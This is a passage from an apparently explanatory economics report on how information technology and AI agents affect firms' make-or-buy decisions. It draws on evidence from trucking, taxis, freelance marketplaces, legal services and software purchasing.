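Zupan credited penalty clauses, the operators' concern for their reputations, the cities' bargaining power and the threat that a city would take over the service. Companies that buy from AI suppliers can use most of the same protections, but these don't prevent every problem. In Prager's national survey, over 20% of communities reported problems such as major disputes, delays or poor quality. Crocker and Masten also point out that these studies had no comparison group, so they can't show whether regulation would have worked better than the contracts.

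### Owners whose plants hardly trade

*Why Do Firms Own Production Chains?*, by Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson, uses data on American plants to study firms that own both an "upstream" plant and a "downstream" plant in an industry that uses the first plant's product. About half of the upstream plants reported no shipments to their firm's downstream plants, and the median plant sent 0.4% of its output to other parts of the firm. That is much less than people usually picture when they think of a vertically integrated firm supplying its own next stage of production.

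The result depends somewhat on which shipments count as internal. In slides for the published version, *Vertical Integration and Input Flows*, the median internal share rises to 4.9% if shipments to any of the firm's plants count, and to 7.2% if shipments to any county where the firm has a suitable plant count. Even with these broader definitions, most upstream plants sell mainly to outsiders.

Atalay and colleagues suggest that firms own these chains to share intangible inputs, such as management skill and know-how. This explanation fits their finding that newly acquired plants come to resemble their new owner's other plants in several ways. It is also similar to Coase's account of Fisher Body, in which General Motors was buying the Fisher brothers' abilities more than control over car bodies.

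Ownership still affects where goods go. *How Wide is the Firm Border?* finds that having one more vertically integrated plant in a destination area increases shipments there by the same amount as a 40% reduction in distance. Both findings can be true because a plant can favor its sister plants and still send most of its output outside the firm.

If know-how is the main reason a firm owns a production chain, cheaper purchasing won't do much to break the chain up. Agents that can be copied could have a larger effect, but they could lead firms to own either more or less. A firm that can put its methods into an agent can improve an acquired plant faster, so it has more reason to buy plants. It could also rent the agent to the plant's current owner instead of buying the plant. Renting is riskier if the customer can learn the methods from the agent and then stop paying.

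### Why a good record is not enough for a forecast

Most tests compare transactions at one moment. They show that a firm is more likely to make a specialized part than a standard one, but not what the firm will do when the cost of buying both falls. Researchers usually observe the firm's final choice and a proxy for t, the transaction cost in the make-or-buy inequality, but rarely the cost of the option the firm rejected. The theory can therefore suggest which activities will move outside the firm first if only t falls, but not how many will move, or whether any will if in-house work also becomes cheaper.

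Firms also choose many of the things that researchers treat as causes. Lafontaine and Slade note that gas stations often changed from full service to self-service when the oil company took over from an independent dealer. A researcher might conclude that the change to self-service caused the takeover, even though one decision produced both. Similarly, a company that has decided to keep its claims department might build an AI agent that fits only that department, and the agent would then look like the reason for keeping it.

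Asset specialization is also hard to measure. Public data rarely record it, so researchers often ask managers to rate it. A manager whose firm has always made a part may rate the part as more specialized for that reason. Lafontaine and Slade also suspect that papers confirming the theory may be easier to publish, though they still judge the overall evidence to be strong.

### What stays specific when the worker can be copied

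An asset can be easy to copy and still be specific. For example, a perfect copy of an insurer's claims rules is worth almost nothing to a hospital. No study has yet measured this for AI agents, so the discussion below applies the older findings by analogy.

Know-how is likely to change the most. Monteverde and Teece's supplier had an advantage because its engineers couldn't easily pass on what they had learned. An agent's notes, test results and, in some cases, model weights can be handed over in minutes. A buyer's ability to switch suppliers would then depend on whether its contract entitles it to a copy. If the supplier keeps everything the agent learned, the first-mover advantage may be larger than before, because the agent can learn from every task without forgetting.

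A firm's data are often scarce without being specific to one trading relationship. Ten years of damage claims would be useful to any insurer, so they would keep much of their value if they moved to another firm. The insurer that owns them has more reason to worry that a supplier will share them with a rival or refuse to return them in a usable form. Some records are specific. Notes on how one repair chain tends to pad its estimates lose most of their value if the insurer stops working with that chain.

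Software that a supplier wrote for one orchestrator's format used to be a specialized asset, but the supplier's agents may now be able to rewrite it for another orchestrator in an afternoon. The supplier's ratings, security approvals and place in the orchestrator's recommendations are harder to move. A supplier that gets 80% of its orders through one orchestrator also depends on it, much as a coal mine depends on a single large customer. Common protocols make it easier to connect to another orchestrator, but they don't make ratings, approvals or recommendations easier to move, or reduce the supplier's dependence on one source of orders.

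Timing could matter less for routine work because a company can start a replacement agent almost at once, unless the replacement needs a person's approval or access to a locked system. Agents change little for specialized physical assets. An agent may find another buyer for a press sooner, but it can't make a press built for one carmaker's doors stamp another's.

Accumulated instructions may turn out to be the most specific asset of all. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer has 2,000 instructions that it has adjusted over several years to suit one supplier's agent. Moving to another supplier once cost $60 per instruction for rewriting and $40 for testing, or $200,000 in total. If an agent can rewrite each instruction for $1 but testing still costs $40, the move costs $82,000. The cost of leaving has fallen by only 59%, even though rewriting is 98% cheaper, and the supplier can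 still raise its price by nearly $82,000 before the insurer would gain by switching. The insurer could reduce that amount by keeping its own library of past claims with known correct decisions and testing every new agent on it. It could then buy from outside with less risk of hold-up, though it would have to build the library before it needed to leave.

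## What earlier information technology did to firm boundaries

Computers and the internet are the nearest precedent for AI agents because they made it cheaper to find suppliers, exchange orders and supervise work at a distance. Economists have spent about forty years forecasting and measuring how these technologies affected firm boundaries, and the evidence is mixed.

### The forecast that markets would gain

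In the mid-1980s, airlines and hospital suppliers were connecting their computers to those of travel agents and hospitals. *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies* (1986) forecast that such links would lead the economy as a whole to rely more on markets and less on managers' decisions inside firms. Malone, Yates and Benjamin published the full argument in 1987.

An outside supplier can usually produce more cheaply than the firm itself, because it uses the same equipment to serve many buyers. But buying takes more coordination than making in-house, since the buyer has to learn about suppliers and guard against being exploited. Information technology lowers coordination costs for both, but it saves more on buying because buying involves more coordination. In an invented example, a part costs 70 to produce in-house and 20 to coordinate, while a supplier charges 50 and coordinating the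 purchase costs another 50. Making the part is cheaper, since it costs 90 in total and buying costs 100. If technology halves both coordination costs, making costs 80 and buying costs 75, so buying becomes cheaper.

The argument depends on coordination costs falling by similar percentages for making and buying. If the cost of coordinating in-house production halves but the cost of coordinating a purchase falls by only a fifth, making is still cheaper, at 80 against 90.

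Malone and colleagues also expected exceptions. They thought firms would use "electronic hierarchies", such as a design database that two departments share, for products that are customized for one buyer or hard to describe. They counted a buyer with a single outside supplier as a hierarchy, so a carmaker that replaced one outside supplier of headlights with ten would count as moving toward markets, even though it owned the same stages of production as before.

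Malone and colleagues' main example was air travel. As computerized reservation systems spread, travel agents' share of bookings doubled from 35% to 70%, while the share handled by the airlines' own sales departments fell. United's system at first offered only United flights, and American's listed every airline but put American flights first. Rival airlines and the regulator eventually forced both to drop the biased listings. Malone and colleagues expected other industries to change in the same way. They also expected "automated buyers' agents" to choose among the many offers by applying each traveler's rules about price, arrival time and seats.

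Almost 20 years later, *Electronic Markets Hypothesis Redux* assessed the forecast. More than 300 publications had cited it, but few had tested it. Consumers had largely behaved as predicted, comparing mortgages, houses and flights online. Online markets between businesses had grown more slowly than expected. Companies cared about quality and flexibility, which are hard to write into a contract, and they had already learned to work with their existing suppliers.

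The consumer evidence has little bearing on firm boundaries, because households can't make their own mortgages or plane tickets. The slower growth between businesses is more relevant, and it fits Williamson's view that search is only one of the costs of using a market.

### Smaller firms and less integrated firms

*Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (Brynjolfsson, Malone, Gurbaxani and Kambil, 1994) was an early statistical test of this question. It compared investment in information technology across industries with four measures of firm size, including employees per firm and sales per firm. Average firm size fell after an industry invested, with the largest decline two to three years later. If AI agents work with a similar delay, data from the first year or two after firms adopt them will understate their effect.

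The 1994 data covered six broad sectors of the American economy. The study attributed the fall in firm size to less vertical integration, but *Information Technology and Firm Boundaries* (Hitt, 1999) points out that the study had not measured integration. A firm can also shrink because it sells an unrelated division or replaces clerks with software.

Hitt measured vertical integration in 549 large firms from 1987 to 1994, using an index based on how much a firm's industries buy from each other. A firm in steel and cars scores high, while a firm in cars and insurance scores low. Firms where computers made up a larger share of costs were less integrated. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with a decrease of 0.74 standard deviations in the index.

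That estimate is too large to take literally. The average firm scored 0.18, and a fall of 0.74 standard deviations is about 0.17, which would leave it with almost no vertical integration. When Hitt compared year-to-year changes within firms, using growth in each firm's stock of computers, the relationship was still negative but much weaker, at 0.15 standard deviations. Causation also ran both ways, because firms that were less integrated for other reasons bought more computers.

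The average firm's integration hardly changed over the eight years, even though its stock of computers grew by roughly 20% to 30% a year after adjusting for falling prices. Either something else pushed firms to integrate, or computers mattered less for the overall trend than the comparison between firms suggests. The index also shows only which industries a firm is in. Atalay and colleagues found that plants under one owner often trade very little with each other, so a firm could sell a steel mill without buying more steel from outsiders.

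Hitt found weaker evidence that computers led firms to diversify. By one estimate, a firm that spent twice the average on information technology would operate in about five more industries than the average of 15. Hitt argues that computers reduced the cost of coordinating both within and between firms, but reduced it more between firms. A firm could then manage more lines of business while owning fewer stages of production in each.

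### Two devices in American trucks

Hitt could observe how much a firm spent on computers but not how it used them. In *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (2003), Baker and Hubbard could distinguish two uses because trucking companies bought different devices for each.

A company with goods to move, called a shipper, can use its own trucks or hire an outside carrier. The owner of a truck decides how it is used in situations the contract doesn't cover, such as how long it should wait at a loading dock. A carrier has a strong reason to find a load for the return trip because it keeps much of the gain, and it knows many shippers who might have one. A shipper's own fleet is better suited to hauls where the driver also unloads, sorts and stores the goods. These service tasks make it harder to plan the next load. Dispatchers, who assign trucks to loads, told Baker and Hubbard that they could predict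 how long a simple delivery would take to within half an hour, but one with many service tasks only to within two or three hours.

In the late 1980s, trucking fleets began to install two kinds of on-board computer. A trip recorder cost about $500 and logged the truck's speed, idling and stops. The driver handed over the data on a floppy disk at the end of the trip. A tracking system cost $3,000 to $4,000 and recorded the same data, but it also showed the dispatcher where the truck was at any moment and let the dispatcher message the driver. Without a tracking system, long-distance drivers had to pull over and phone in every three or four hours.

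Trip recorders improved monitoring by showing how long a driver had spent at each stop, which made it harder to dawdle while unloading and then speed to make up the time. Their data arrived too late to help find the next load. Tracking systems improved both monitoring and the matching of trucks with loads. By 1997 they had increased the distance that adopters' trucks traveled with cargo by 13%.

### Why the devices should have opposite effects

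Baker and Hubbard's model shows how each device changes the choice between a carrier's truck and a shipper's own. Let g be how productive it is to search for return loads when the driver only drives, s the amount of service the driver provides, and u how much each unit of service interferes with that search. In the model, a carrier that owns the truck searches twice as hard as a broker who finds loads for a shipper's truck, because the broker keeps less of the gain. The extra effort is worth (g − us)²/8.

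But a carrier also looks for other customers who could take the truck instead, so that it can bargain for a better price. If b is how productive that search is, the wasted effort costs b²/8. For a given amount of service, hiring a carrier is therefore better when

g − us > b.

Suppose g is 10, u is 1, s is 2 and b is 7. The left side is 8, so the shipper should hire a carrier. Trip recorders then make service work easier to supervise, and the shipper asks drivers to do more of it. If this raises s to 4, the left side falls to 6, and the shipper should use its own truck. If a tracking system then raises g to 12, the left side returns to 8, and hiring a carrier is better again.

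The model predicts that trip recorders will lead shippers to own more trucks. Because tracking systems also improve monitoring, they could either increase or decrease shipper ownership overall, but the model predicts that they will favor it less than trip recorders do.

### What happened to the trucks

Baker and Hubbard tested this with government surveys of about 72,000 tractor-trailers in 1987, 1992 and 1997. Almost no trucks had on-board computers in 1987, but 19% had them in 1992 and 34% in 1997. The surveys covered different trucks each time, so they grouped similar hauls, such as long-distance hauls of chemicals in tank trucks based in New Jersey, and followed each group over time. The table gives the share of trucks in shippers' own fleets. Baker and Hubbard sorted the groups separately for each period.

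| Groups of hauls | 1987 to 1992 | 1992 to 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Few on-board computers added | 54% to 54% | 57% to 55% |
| Many added, mostly trip recorders | 50% to 54% | 50% to 54% |
| Many added, mostly tracking systems | 33% to 32% | 42% to 39% |

Their regressions, which adjust for other differences, show the same pattern. When trip recorders spread to another 20% of the trucks in a group, the share in shippers' own fleets rose by about 2 percentage points. When 20% of the trucks switched from trip recorders to tracking systems, carriers' share rose by about 3 points. Going straight from no device to a tracking system therefore raised carriers' share by about 1 point for every 20% of trucks. These shifts are small, but the split between shippers' fleets and carriers had barely moved for years, and the deregulation of trucking had changed it by no more than 2 points.

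If this explanation is right, trip recorders should matter only where drivers can usefully handle the goods, and a further test supports this. For packaged food and mixed cargo, 20% more trip recorders went with a rise of about 3 percentage points in the share of shippers' own trucks. There was no clear change for lumber, machinery and other goods that drivers seldom unload. If trip recorders had simply been popular with growing private fleets, the pattern would probably have appeared for every kind of cargo.

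The evidence on cause and effect is weaker. Shippers' changing needs might have led them both to buy a device and to change their fleets. To check this, Baker and Hubbard looked for influences on adoption that should not directly affect ownership. One was how far trucks drove outside their home state, because on-board computers simplify the records for state fuel taxes. The results again suggested that tracking systems moved hauls toward carriers. Baker and Hubbard could not separate the effects of monitoring and matching, because none of these influences predicted adoption of one device without the other.

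Historians such as Alfred Chandler credit the telegraph with making large, integrated firms possible, but in trucking, better communication favored smaller and less integrated firms. Baker and Hubbard explain the difference by separating coordination from incentives. Better matching helps markets more than firms because, as Hayek argued, markets are good at using scattered information. Better monitoring helps firms more, since Holmstrom and Milgrom argued that firms are good at balancing the incentives of people with several tasks. Baker and Hubbard concluded that information technology had made trucking firms both larger and smaller.

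### When monitoring replaces ownership

Some drivers own the trucks they drive and work for carriers as contractors. *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (Baker and Hubbard, 2004) examined how on-board computers affected this arrangement. Drivers who own their trucks pay for the wear, so they have a reason to drive at a steady, moderate speed. An employee may prefer to drive fast and take a longer break. But by industry custom, an owner can refuse a load. A dispatcher who has found a profitable load for the return trip may then have to bargain with a driver who is hundreds of miles away.

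On-board computers let carriers check how their employees drove, so carriers no longer needed drivers to own their trucks to get careful driving. The computers did not solve the bargaining problem. The share of tractor-trailers owned by their drivers fell from 14.6% in 1987 to 10.1% in 1992. Among trucks that usually worked more than 200 miles from base, where drivers have more opportunity to speed and then rest, it fell from 21.1% to 13.9%. Baker and Hubbard attribute between a quarter and half of the overall fall to on-board computers.

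Fuel use offers some evidence that drivers changed their behavior. Long-distance trucks with trip recorders traveled further per gallon than trucks without them, and the difference was 0.16 miles per gallon greater for trucks driven by employees than for trucks driven by their owners. Better maintenance alone should have helped both groups equally. For a truck that covered 100,000 miles a year, the extra 0.16 miles per gallon saved about $620 a year at the fuel prices of the time.

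The result depends partly on the method. The main estimates use only the 426 groups of hauls that had both driver-owners and employee drivers in both years. A second method, which adjusts for small samples, uses all 3,676 groups and gives a similar result. A simpler calculation on all the groups gives an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Baker and Hubbard point out that nearly half of the groups had no driver-owners in either year, so ownership by drivers could not fall there.

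### A counterexample from taxis

Rawley and Simcoe (2012), in *Information Technology, Productivity, and Asset Ownership*, found that computerized dispatch led taxi firms to own more of their cabs than they otherwise would have, so better matching does not always favor markets. They studied 244 American taxi firms between 1992 and 1997, when firms were generally reducing the share of cabs they owned. Firms that adopted computerized dispatch went from owning 86% of their cabs to 69%, while the others went from 91% to 62%. The adopters' share fell by 17 points and the others' by 29, so adopters owned about 12 points more of their cabs than if their share had fallen as much as the others' did.

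The explanation starts from drivers' skill. Suppose a driver finds a passenger alone with probability a, and the dispatch system finds one with probability d. Since a cab can take only one fare at a time, the system raises the chance of finding a fare by only (1 − a)d. If d is 0.5, the increase is 0.5 for a newcomer who never finds passengers alone, but 0.1 for a veteran who finds one with probability 0.8. The company therefore earns more by buying cabs and renting them to newcomers, along with the dispatch service, than by selling the service to veterans who own their cabs.

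Monitoring probably played little part. Taxi drivers usually pay the company a fixed fee and keep the fares, so the company has less need to watch them.

Better matching may move assets toward whoever does the matching, which would reconcile the trucking and taxi results. Carriers, which match trucks with loads from many shippers, gained trucks from shippers. Taxi companies match cabs with passengers, and those that replaced their old systems held on to more cabs than those that didn't. In one set of estimates from the 2004 study, tracking systems also moved trucks from drivers to the companies that dispatched them. A shipper outsources when it hires a carrier instead of using its own truck, and a taxi company integrates when it buys a driver's cab, but in both cases the asset goes to the firm that pools demand from many customers. This interpretation rests on three results from two industries,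 so it needs testing elsewhere.

### Larger firms that own fewer stages

Later research has linked information technology to both larger firms and more outsourcing. Erik Brynjolfsson, Wang Jin and Xiupeng Wang reported in 2023 that American firms that invested more in information technology grew larger, particularly in sales. An article in ProMarket about their work uses the phrase "scale without mass". For example, a chain that has put a procedure into software can use it in a thousand branches without hiring proportionally more staff. James Bessen linked rising concentration in American industries to software that large firms develop for their own use, which smaller rivals can't simply buy.

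In a 2017 study of American firms, Teresa Fort found that those using electronic networks to coordinate shipments were more likely to pay other companies to do manufacturing work for them, especially in industries where they could easily send product specifications electronically. This is close to what Malone and colleagues had predicted for products that are easy to describe. The effect of using these networks was stronger for suppliers in the United States than for foreign ones.

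These findings are compatible because a firm can grow while doing a smaller share of the work behind each sale. For example, a company with sales of $100 million might buy $40 million of inputs from other firms, so its own work accounts for 60% of the value of its sales. If it later sells $300 million and buys $210 million of inputs, its own work grows from $60 million to $90 million but falls to 30% of sales. If the whole market stays at $1 billion, the company's market share also rises from 10% to 30%. The firm is then larger and less vertically integrated, and its industry is probably more concentrated.

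The 1994 finding that firms became smaller is harder to reconcile with the later research because both concern size. Part of the difference may come from the measure, since average firm size falls if many small firms enter an industry, even if its largest firms are growing. The technology also changed. Much early business computing handled orders, accounts and records, whereas Bessen's explanation concerns large proprietary systems that only big firms could afford to build.

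Who makes decisions inside a firm is a separate question from where its boundaries lie. In a 2014 paper, Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen compared information technology with communication technology in American and European manufacturers. Plant managers and workers had more autonomy where software gave them better information, because they could solve more problems without asking. They had less autonomy where internal networks made it easier to pass questions up the hierarchy. An AI agent can answer a worker's question on the spot or send every detail to headquarters, so its effect on local decisions will depend on how the company sets it up.

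### Which parts of the precedent apply to AI agents

Some uses of AI agents resemble the trip recorder. An insurer's AI agent could read every claims file, measure how long each step took and flag refusals that don't match the policy. This would make it easier to supervise employees whose work requires judgment, which is harder to measure than speed. The trucking results suggest that insurers would then keep more of this work in-house.

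Better monitoring weakens the case for whichever arrangement a firm adopted to cope without it, whether that was employment or independent contracting. Trucking carriers had let drivers own their trucks partly because the carriers couldn't monitor driving, so monitoring weakened the case for independent drivers. The electronics manufacturers in Holmström's example employed their own salespeople because sales work was hard to evaluate. If AI agents could evaluate that work from records of sales calls, the manufacturers could hire outside representatives instead.

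Other uses of agents resemble the tracking system. An agent could ask a hundred repair shops which of them has a free bay this afternoon, and rearrange the bookings when a job overruns. An independent shop can fill its bays with cars from several insurers, so it would gain more from this than a shop that serves only its owner. The taxi results suggest that the orchestrator that sends the cars might start buying shops if it becomes more valuable than a shop's own contacts with customers.

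Many agents will do both, as tracking systems did. Researchers therefore won't be able to tell which way boundaries should move by counting how many companies use agents. They would need to know what the agents are used for, much as Baker and Hubbard needed to know which device was in each truck.

The comparison fails in two ways. An AI agent can both assess the claim and monitor the person who used to assess it, whereas a trip recorder could only monitor the truck's driver. Malone and colleagues also assumed that technology would make coordination cheaper without reducing the advantage of outside producers. Agents can reduce that advantage by making in-house production cheaper too, as in the insurer's make-or-buy decision.

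Many copies of an agent can also run at once. A truck can make only one trip at a time, so someone needs the final say over where it goes, which is why ownership mattered so much in trucking. An insurer and its supplier can both run copies of the same agent without interfering with each other. They are more likely to disagree over things that remain scarce, such as access to customers or to a repair shop's bays.

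A trip recorder measured speed and stops, and the driver did not write the log, whereas an agent's log may include its own account of why it refused a claim. Even a complete list of the agent's steps would not show whether the decision was sound. A driver who is monitored may slow down to keep a job, but a company that finds a fault in an agent has to correct or replace it.

Finally, the evidence comes from a period when coordination was still expensive. Hitt expected coordination costs to matter less to where firms draw their boundaries as those costs approached zero. An insurer that could coordinate equally well with its own staff and with any supplier would choose between them on other grounds, such as who holds the claims data and who can be trusted with a difficult case.

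## What firms have bought and made since generative AI arrived

Most companies began using generative AI only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and agents that can work through long tasks on their own came later. Researchers therefore have less evidence on AI than they had on computers in trucking, and much of the AI evidence stops in 2024 or 2025. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on the labor market are small and mixed so far, so changes in firm boundaries should appear first in the work that AI does best.

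### Freelancers and AI subscriptions

Companies buy freelance writing, design and programming in small jobs on marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr, and language models can do many of those jobs. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) tracks the spending of companies that pay their bills through Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software and employs Stevens as director of applied sciences. The records cover payments to seven freelance marketplaces and to the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic from 2021 to 2025.

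From the last quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of these companies' spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the AI developers' share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the companies that had paid a marketplace in spring 2022 paid none in spring 2025.

Some of that fall would have happened without AI. Stevens included only companies that were already paying a marketplace in both of the first two quarters of 2022. Some of those companies would have finished their projects and left by 2025, and the sample has no newcomers to replace them. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang found a much smaller change on Upwork, where they followed 49,610 freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7%, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026).

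Interest rates are another possible cause. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes a study in which job postings in AI-exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, as rates were rising. Companies cutting costs may have cut freelancers too.

To isolate the effect of AI, Stevens compared companies that had relied heavily on freelancers with those that had not. By the third quarter of 2025, the heaviest users' marketplace share had fallen by 15 percentage points relative to the lightest users', and their AI share had risen by 0.8 points. Stevens estimates that the heaviest users spent about three cents more on AI for each dollar less they spent on freelancers, though the rounded changes in shares imply about five cents, and the paper's claim of a 20- to 25-fold saving implies four or five. For companies with the next-highest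 reliance on freelancers, the estimate is 30 cents, but it is statistically significant only in the last quarter.

This comparison sorts companies by their freelance spending in spring 2022 and then measures how far that spending fell. A company with an unusually large freelance project that quarter would be in the top group and spend less later, whether or not it used AI. Stevens also notes that the heaviest users' spending was already unusual in late 2021. The three cents covers only the price of the AI, not the cost of employees who write the prompts and check the results, or of any engineers or servers the company adds.

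### Whether the work has come in-house

When an employee uses a model to write a product description that a freelancer used to write, the company directs the work itself. By Coase's definition, the task has moved inside the firm, but the firm now buys the main input from an AI developer.

If a firm replaces freelancers with AI, its accounts would probably show it as more vertically integrated, even if it hired no one. Suppose a firm has sales of $1 million and buys $400,000 of goods and services, including $50,000 of freelance work. If AI replaces the freelancers at three cents per dollar of their work, the firm spends $1,500 on AI and its total purchases fall to $351,500. Its own work, measured as sales minus purchases, rises from 60% to about 65% of sales. If the AI costs 30 cents per dollar instead, the share rises to 63.5%.

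The Ramp data are evidence against dispersal for small, standard jobs. They offer little support for Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's version of consolidation, since they don't show that these firms grew or that headquarters took over more decisions. They do suggest that a few AI developers are replacing many small suppliers.

The companies' combined spending on freelancers and AI rose from 0.66% to 2.99% of the total. Even if they spent 30 cents on AI for every dollar they cut from freelancers, replacing freelancers would account for only about 0.16 of the 2.85 percentage points that went to AI. The rest may have replaced employees' time or other suppliers, or paid for work that nobody did before, and each of these would affect the firm's boundary differently.

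SmarterArticles reports that the Upwork study also found a change in how companies hire for the work they still buy. In the categories most exposed to AI, freelancers' profiles, education, job histories and ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rates became more useful. If clients increasingly treat freelancers as interchangeable, this work is becoming more like the standard goods that Williamson expected firms to buy on the market. AI may be bringing some freelance work in-house while making the rest easier to buy.

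### Garicano's case for doing it yourself

In a 2026 Brookings paper, *The Vanishing Advantage of Specialization*, the economist Luis Garicano makes a general argument that AI may erode specialists' cost advantage and shift production toward the organizations that used to hire them. This summary of his argument comes from *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026).

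In a column available in Arabic as *هل ينهي الذكاء الاصطناعي قروناً من «التخصص»؟* (2026), *Financial Times* columnist Soumaya Keynes explains that AI could make complicated specialist work so easy that doing it in-house costs less than coordinating with an outside expert. An economics columnist, for example, might build her own website instead of hiring a freelance engineer. Garicano thinks this reversal in the division of labor would make AI different from every earlier technological advance.

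To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a tax rule takes 100 hours to learn. That comes to 0.1 hours per use for a specialist who applies it 1,000 times, and 20 hours per use for a company that needs it five times. Explaining the company's situation to the specialist takes three hours each time, so the company hires the specialist. If AI cuts the learning to five hours, the company needs only one hour per use and does the work itself. But if agents also cut the explaining to half an hour, hiring the specialist once again takes less time. Klein and Wieczorek's forecast that specialists will win depends on whether the cost of keeping up with new rules stays high.

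Keynes also cites OpenAI data in which about 17% of work-related messages concern tasks from occupations other than the user's. The data do not show whether these users would otherwise have paid another firm, asked a colleague or left the task undone.

Garicano does not expect AI to split every job into separate tasks. In a talk summarized by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, he said tasks stay bundled when actions need to be synchronized, when knowledge from one task helps with another, or when results can only be measured jointly. A radiologist, for instance, talks to patients, consults surgeons and decides hard cases besides reading scans. By this reasoning, a client would take over the first draft of a contract well before it took over all of its outside lawyer's work.

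Some professionals expect a similar shift. In *AI Is Coming for the Economic Consulting Industry*, Birjandi and Zadeh (2026) predict that the consultants who prepare economic evidence for lawsuits will lose business and that workers will move to clients' in-house units. They give no data on how much work has moved.

### What has happened to legal work

Legal services are a better test, because a client can do the work itself, hire an expensive firm or hire a cheaper one. Zhang and colleagues studied all three choices in the United States. They work for micro1, which produces three of the legal AI benchmarks they cite, but their figures on courts, employment and revenue come from other organizations.

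The clearest change is in how often people represent themselves in court. From 2005 to 2022, the share of federal civil cases, excluding prisoner petitions, in which at least one party represented itself ranged from 9.5% to 12.1%. It reached 16.8% in fiscal 2025. Zhang and colleagues compared this share with the share for prisoner petitions in the same 89 court districts, to cancel out anything that affected a whole district. Relative to prisoner petitions, self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points, or 5.7 after they removed an earlier upward trend.

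Prisoners are an imperfect comparison group because more than 90% of their petitions already involved someone without a lawyer, leaving little room for a general rise in self-representation to show up. An alternative calculation using odds, which partly accounts for this, still gives a large relative increase.

Differences between types of case also suggest that AI contributed to the rise in people suing without a lawyer. In civil rights suits, where the plaintiff has to write a complaint, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from an average of 26% to 38%. Small-claims filings in California, which need only a one-page form, did not rise.

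Households kept paying lawyers after generative AI arrived. Their spending on legal services was 12.1% above its pre-2020 trend in 2025, though it had already been above that trend before ChatGPT. Between fiscal 2022 and 2025, federal cases with a self-represented party grew by 86%, while cases where everyone had a lawyer grew by 21%. Some people who filed their own suits would probably not have sued before. AI can therefore lead people to do more work for themselves without buying less.

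Companies show no comparable shift. Among lawyers employed in the private sector, the share working outside law firms rose from 22.8% in 2010 to 28.7% in 2019, and was 29.0% in 2024. Industries that adopted AI faster did not hire more in-house lawyers either. This is evidence against a large, early move of the kind Garicano describes, but it can't rule out a modest one. Within states, the ratio of in-house to law-firm lawyers was about 4% higher in 2024 than in 2019, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 6% lower to 14% higher.

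Employment figures may also miss work that moves in-house, since an in-house lawyer with AI can take on more work without the department hiring anyone. The Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession cites a 2025 survey in which 65% of corporate legal departments had deliberately kept work in-house over the previous two years. The share expecting to spend more on outside lawyers had fallen from 58% to 37%. These answers don't show how much work the departments kept or whether AI was the reason.

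The hundred highest-earning American law firms reported 13% more revenue in 2025. In a separate sample of 50 of these firms, billable hours grew by 0.1% and hourly rates rose by about 9%. Midsize firms' hours grew by roughly 5% in the second half of the year. Companies appear to be sending more routine work to cheaper firms, which typically charge around $600 an hour, compared with more than $1,000 at the top firms. This changes which outside firm does the work, but not the client's boundary. Companies were already making this shift before generative AI, so the 2025 figures don't show how much AI added to it.

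Zhang and colleagues' model explains why cheaper competitors might lead an expensive law firm to raise its prices. Suppose each extra dollar on the firm's hourly rate loses it 1% of its price-sensitive work but only 0.2% of the rest. If the firm doesn't use AI, its best markup over cost is 1 divided by the average of these two percentages, weighted by the amount of each kind of work. When half of its work is price-sensitive, the average is 0.6% and the markup is $167 an hour. If cheaper firms take enough of that work that only a fifth of what remains is price-sensitive, the average falls to 0.36% and the markup rises to $278. An analyst who saw only the higher prices might wrongly conclude that clients had become more dependent on outside lawyers.

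One possible reason companies have not moved more legal work in-house is that AI still struggles to finish it. On a benchmark made by the legal AI company Harvey, the best system met every requirement on about 7% of tasks in May 2026 and 25% in October. In a separate run of the benchmark, a model met about 83% of the individual requirements. A company can use such a model to speed up its own lawyers, but can't yet hand it whole matters. Because the pass rate is rising so fast, employment data from 2024 are a weak guide to what companies will do next.

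A company's own lawyers can also keep evidence and sign documents, so the need for accountability assets does not explain why the work stays with outside firms. The stability is therefore not clear evidence for Hydari and Muzaffar's prediction that responsibility will keep firms' boundaries where they are.

### Building software instead of subscribing to it

In the first quarter of 2026, an index of American software companies' shares fell by about 25% amid investors' fears that customers would use coding agents to build software in-house instead of subscribing to it. In *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, Klotz (2026) considers those fears overstated for most business software.

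One reason is that writing a program is usually the smaller part of its cost. Common estimates put running, maintaining and improving it at 60% to 80% of its lifetime cost. If writing it is 30% of that cost and agents make this part 80% cheaper, the total falls by only 24%. Software vendors can also use the same agents to improve their products.

The first part of this argument will weaken if agents also take over maintenance. Klotz describes an emerging ability of agents to watch a running program, find faults and write the repairs. If agents also halved the other 70% of the cost, the total would fall by 59%. The company would still need someone to decide what the program should do and to answer for its failures.

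Klotz expects companies to build both simple utilities and custom applications that set them apart from competitors. They would mostly keep buying regulated software and the systems their operations depend on. Building custom applications fits transaction cost theory, but the theory predicted that companies would buy standard utilities, just as it predicted that they would buy standard freelance work.

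In both cases, the least specific work seems easiest to bring in-house. AI has lowered *m*, the in-house cost in the make-or-buy inequality, most for simple, common tasks. Firms could already buy such tasks at a low price and transaction cost, but even a cheap supplier can't easily compete with an employee who gets the same result in two minutes. The older tests of the theory compared transactions from before firms had that option.

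A company that builds software with agents also depends more on outsiders than it did when it wrote software by hand. Klotz calls the arrangement a hybrid, because the company owns the code but relies on an outside AI developer to produce and maintain it. If the AI developer raises its prices, the company can keep running the program and look for another agent to maintain it, whereas a company that stops paying for a software subscription loses the program.

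Neither Klotz's study nor the fall in share prices confirms that companies are replacing purchased software on a large scale. The study is conceptual and has no data on what companies have built or which subscriptions they have cancelled, and the fall in share prices reflects what investors expected.

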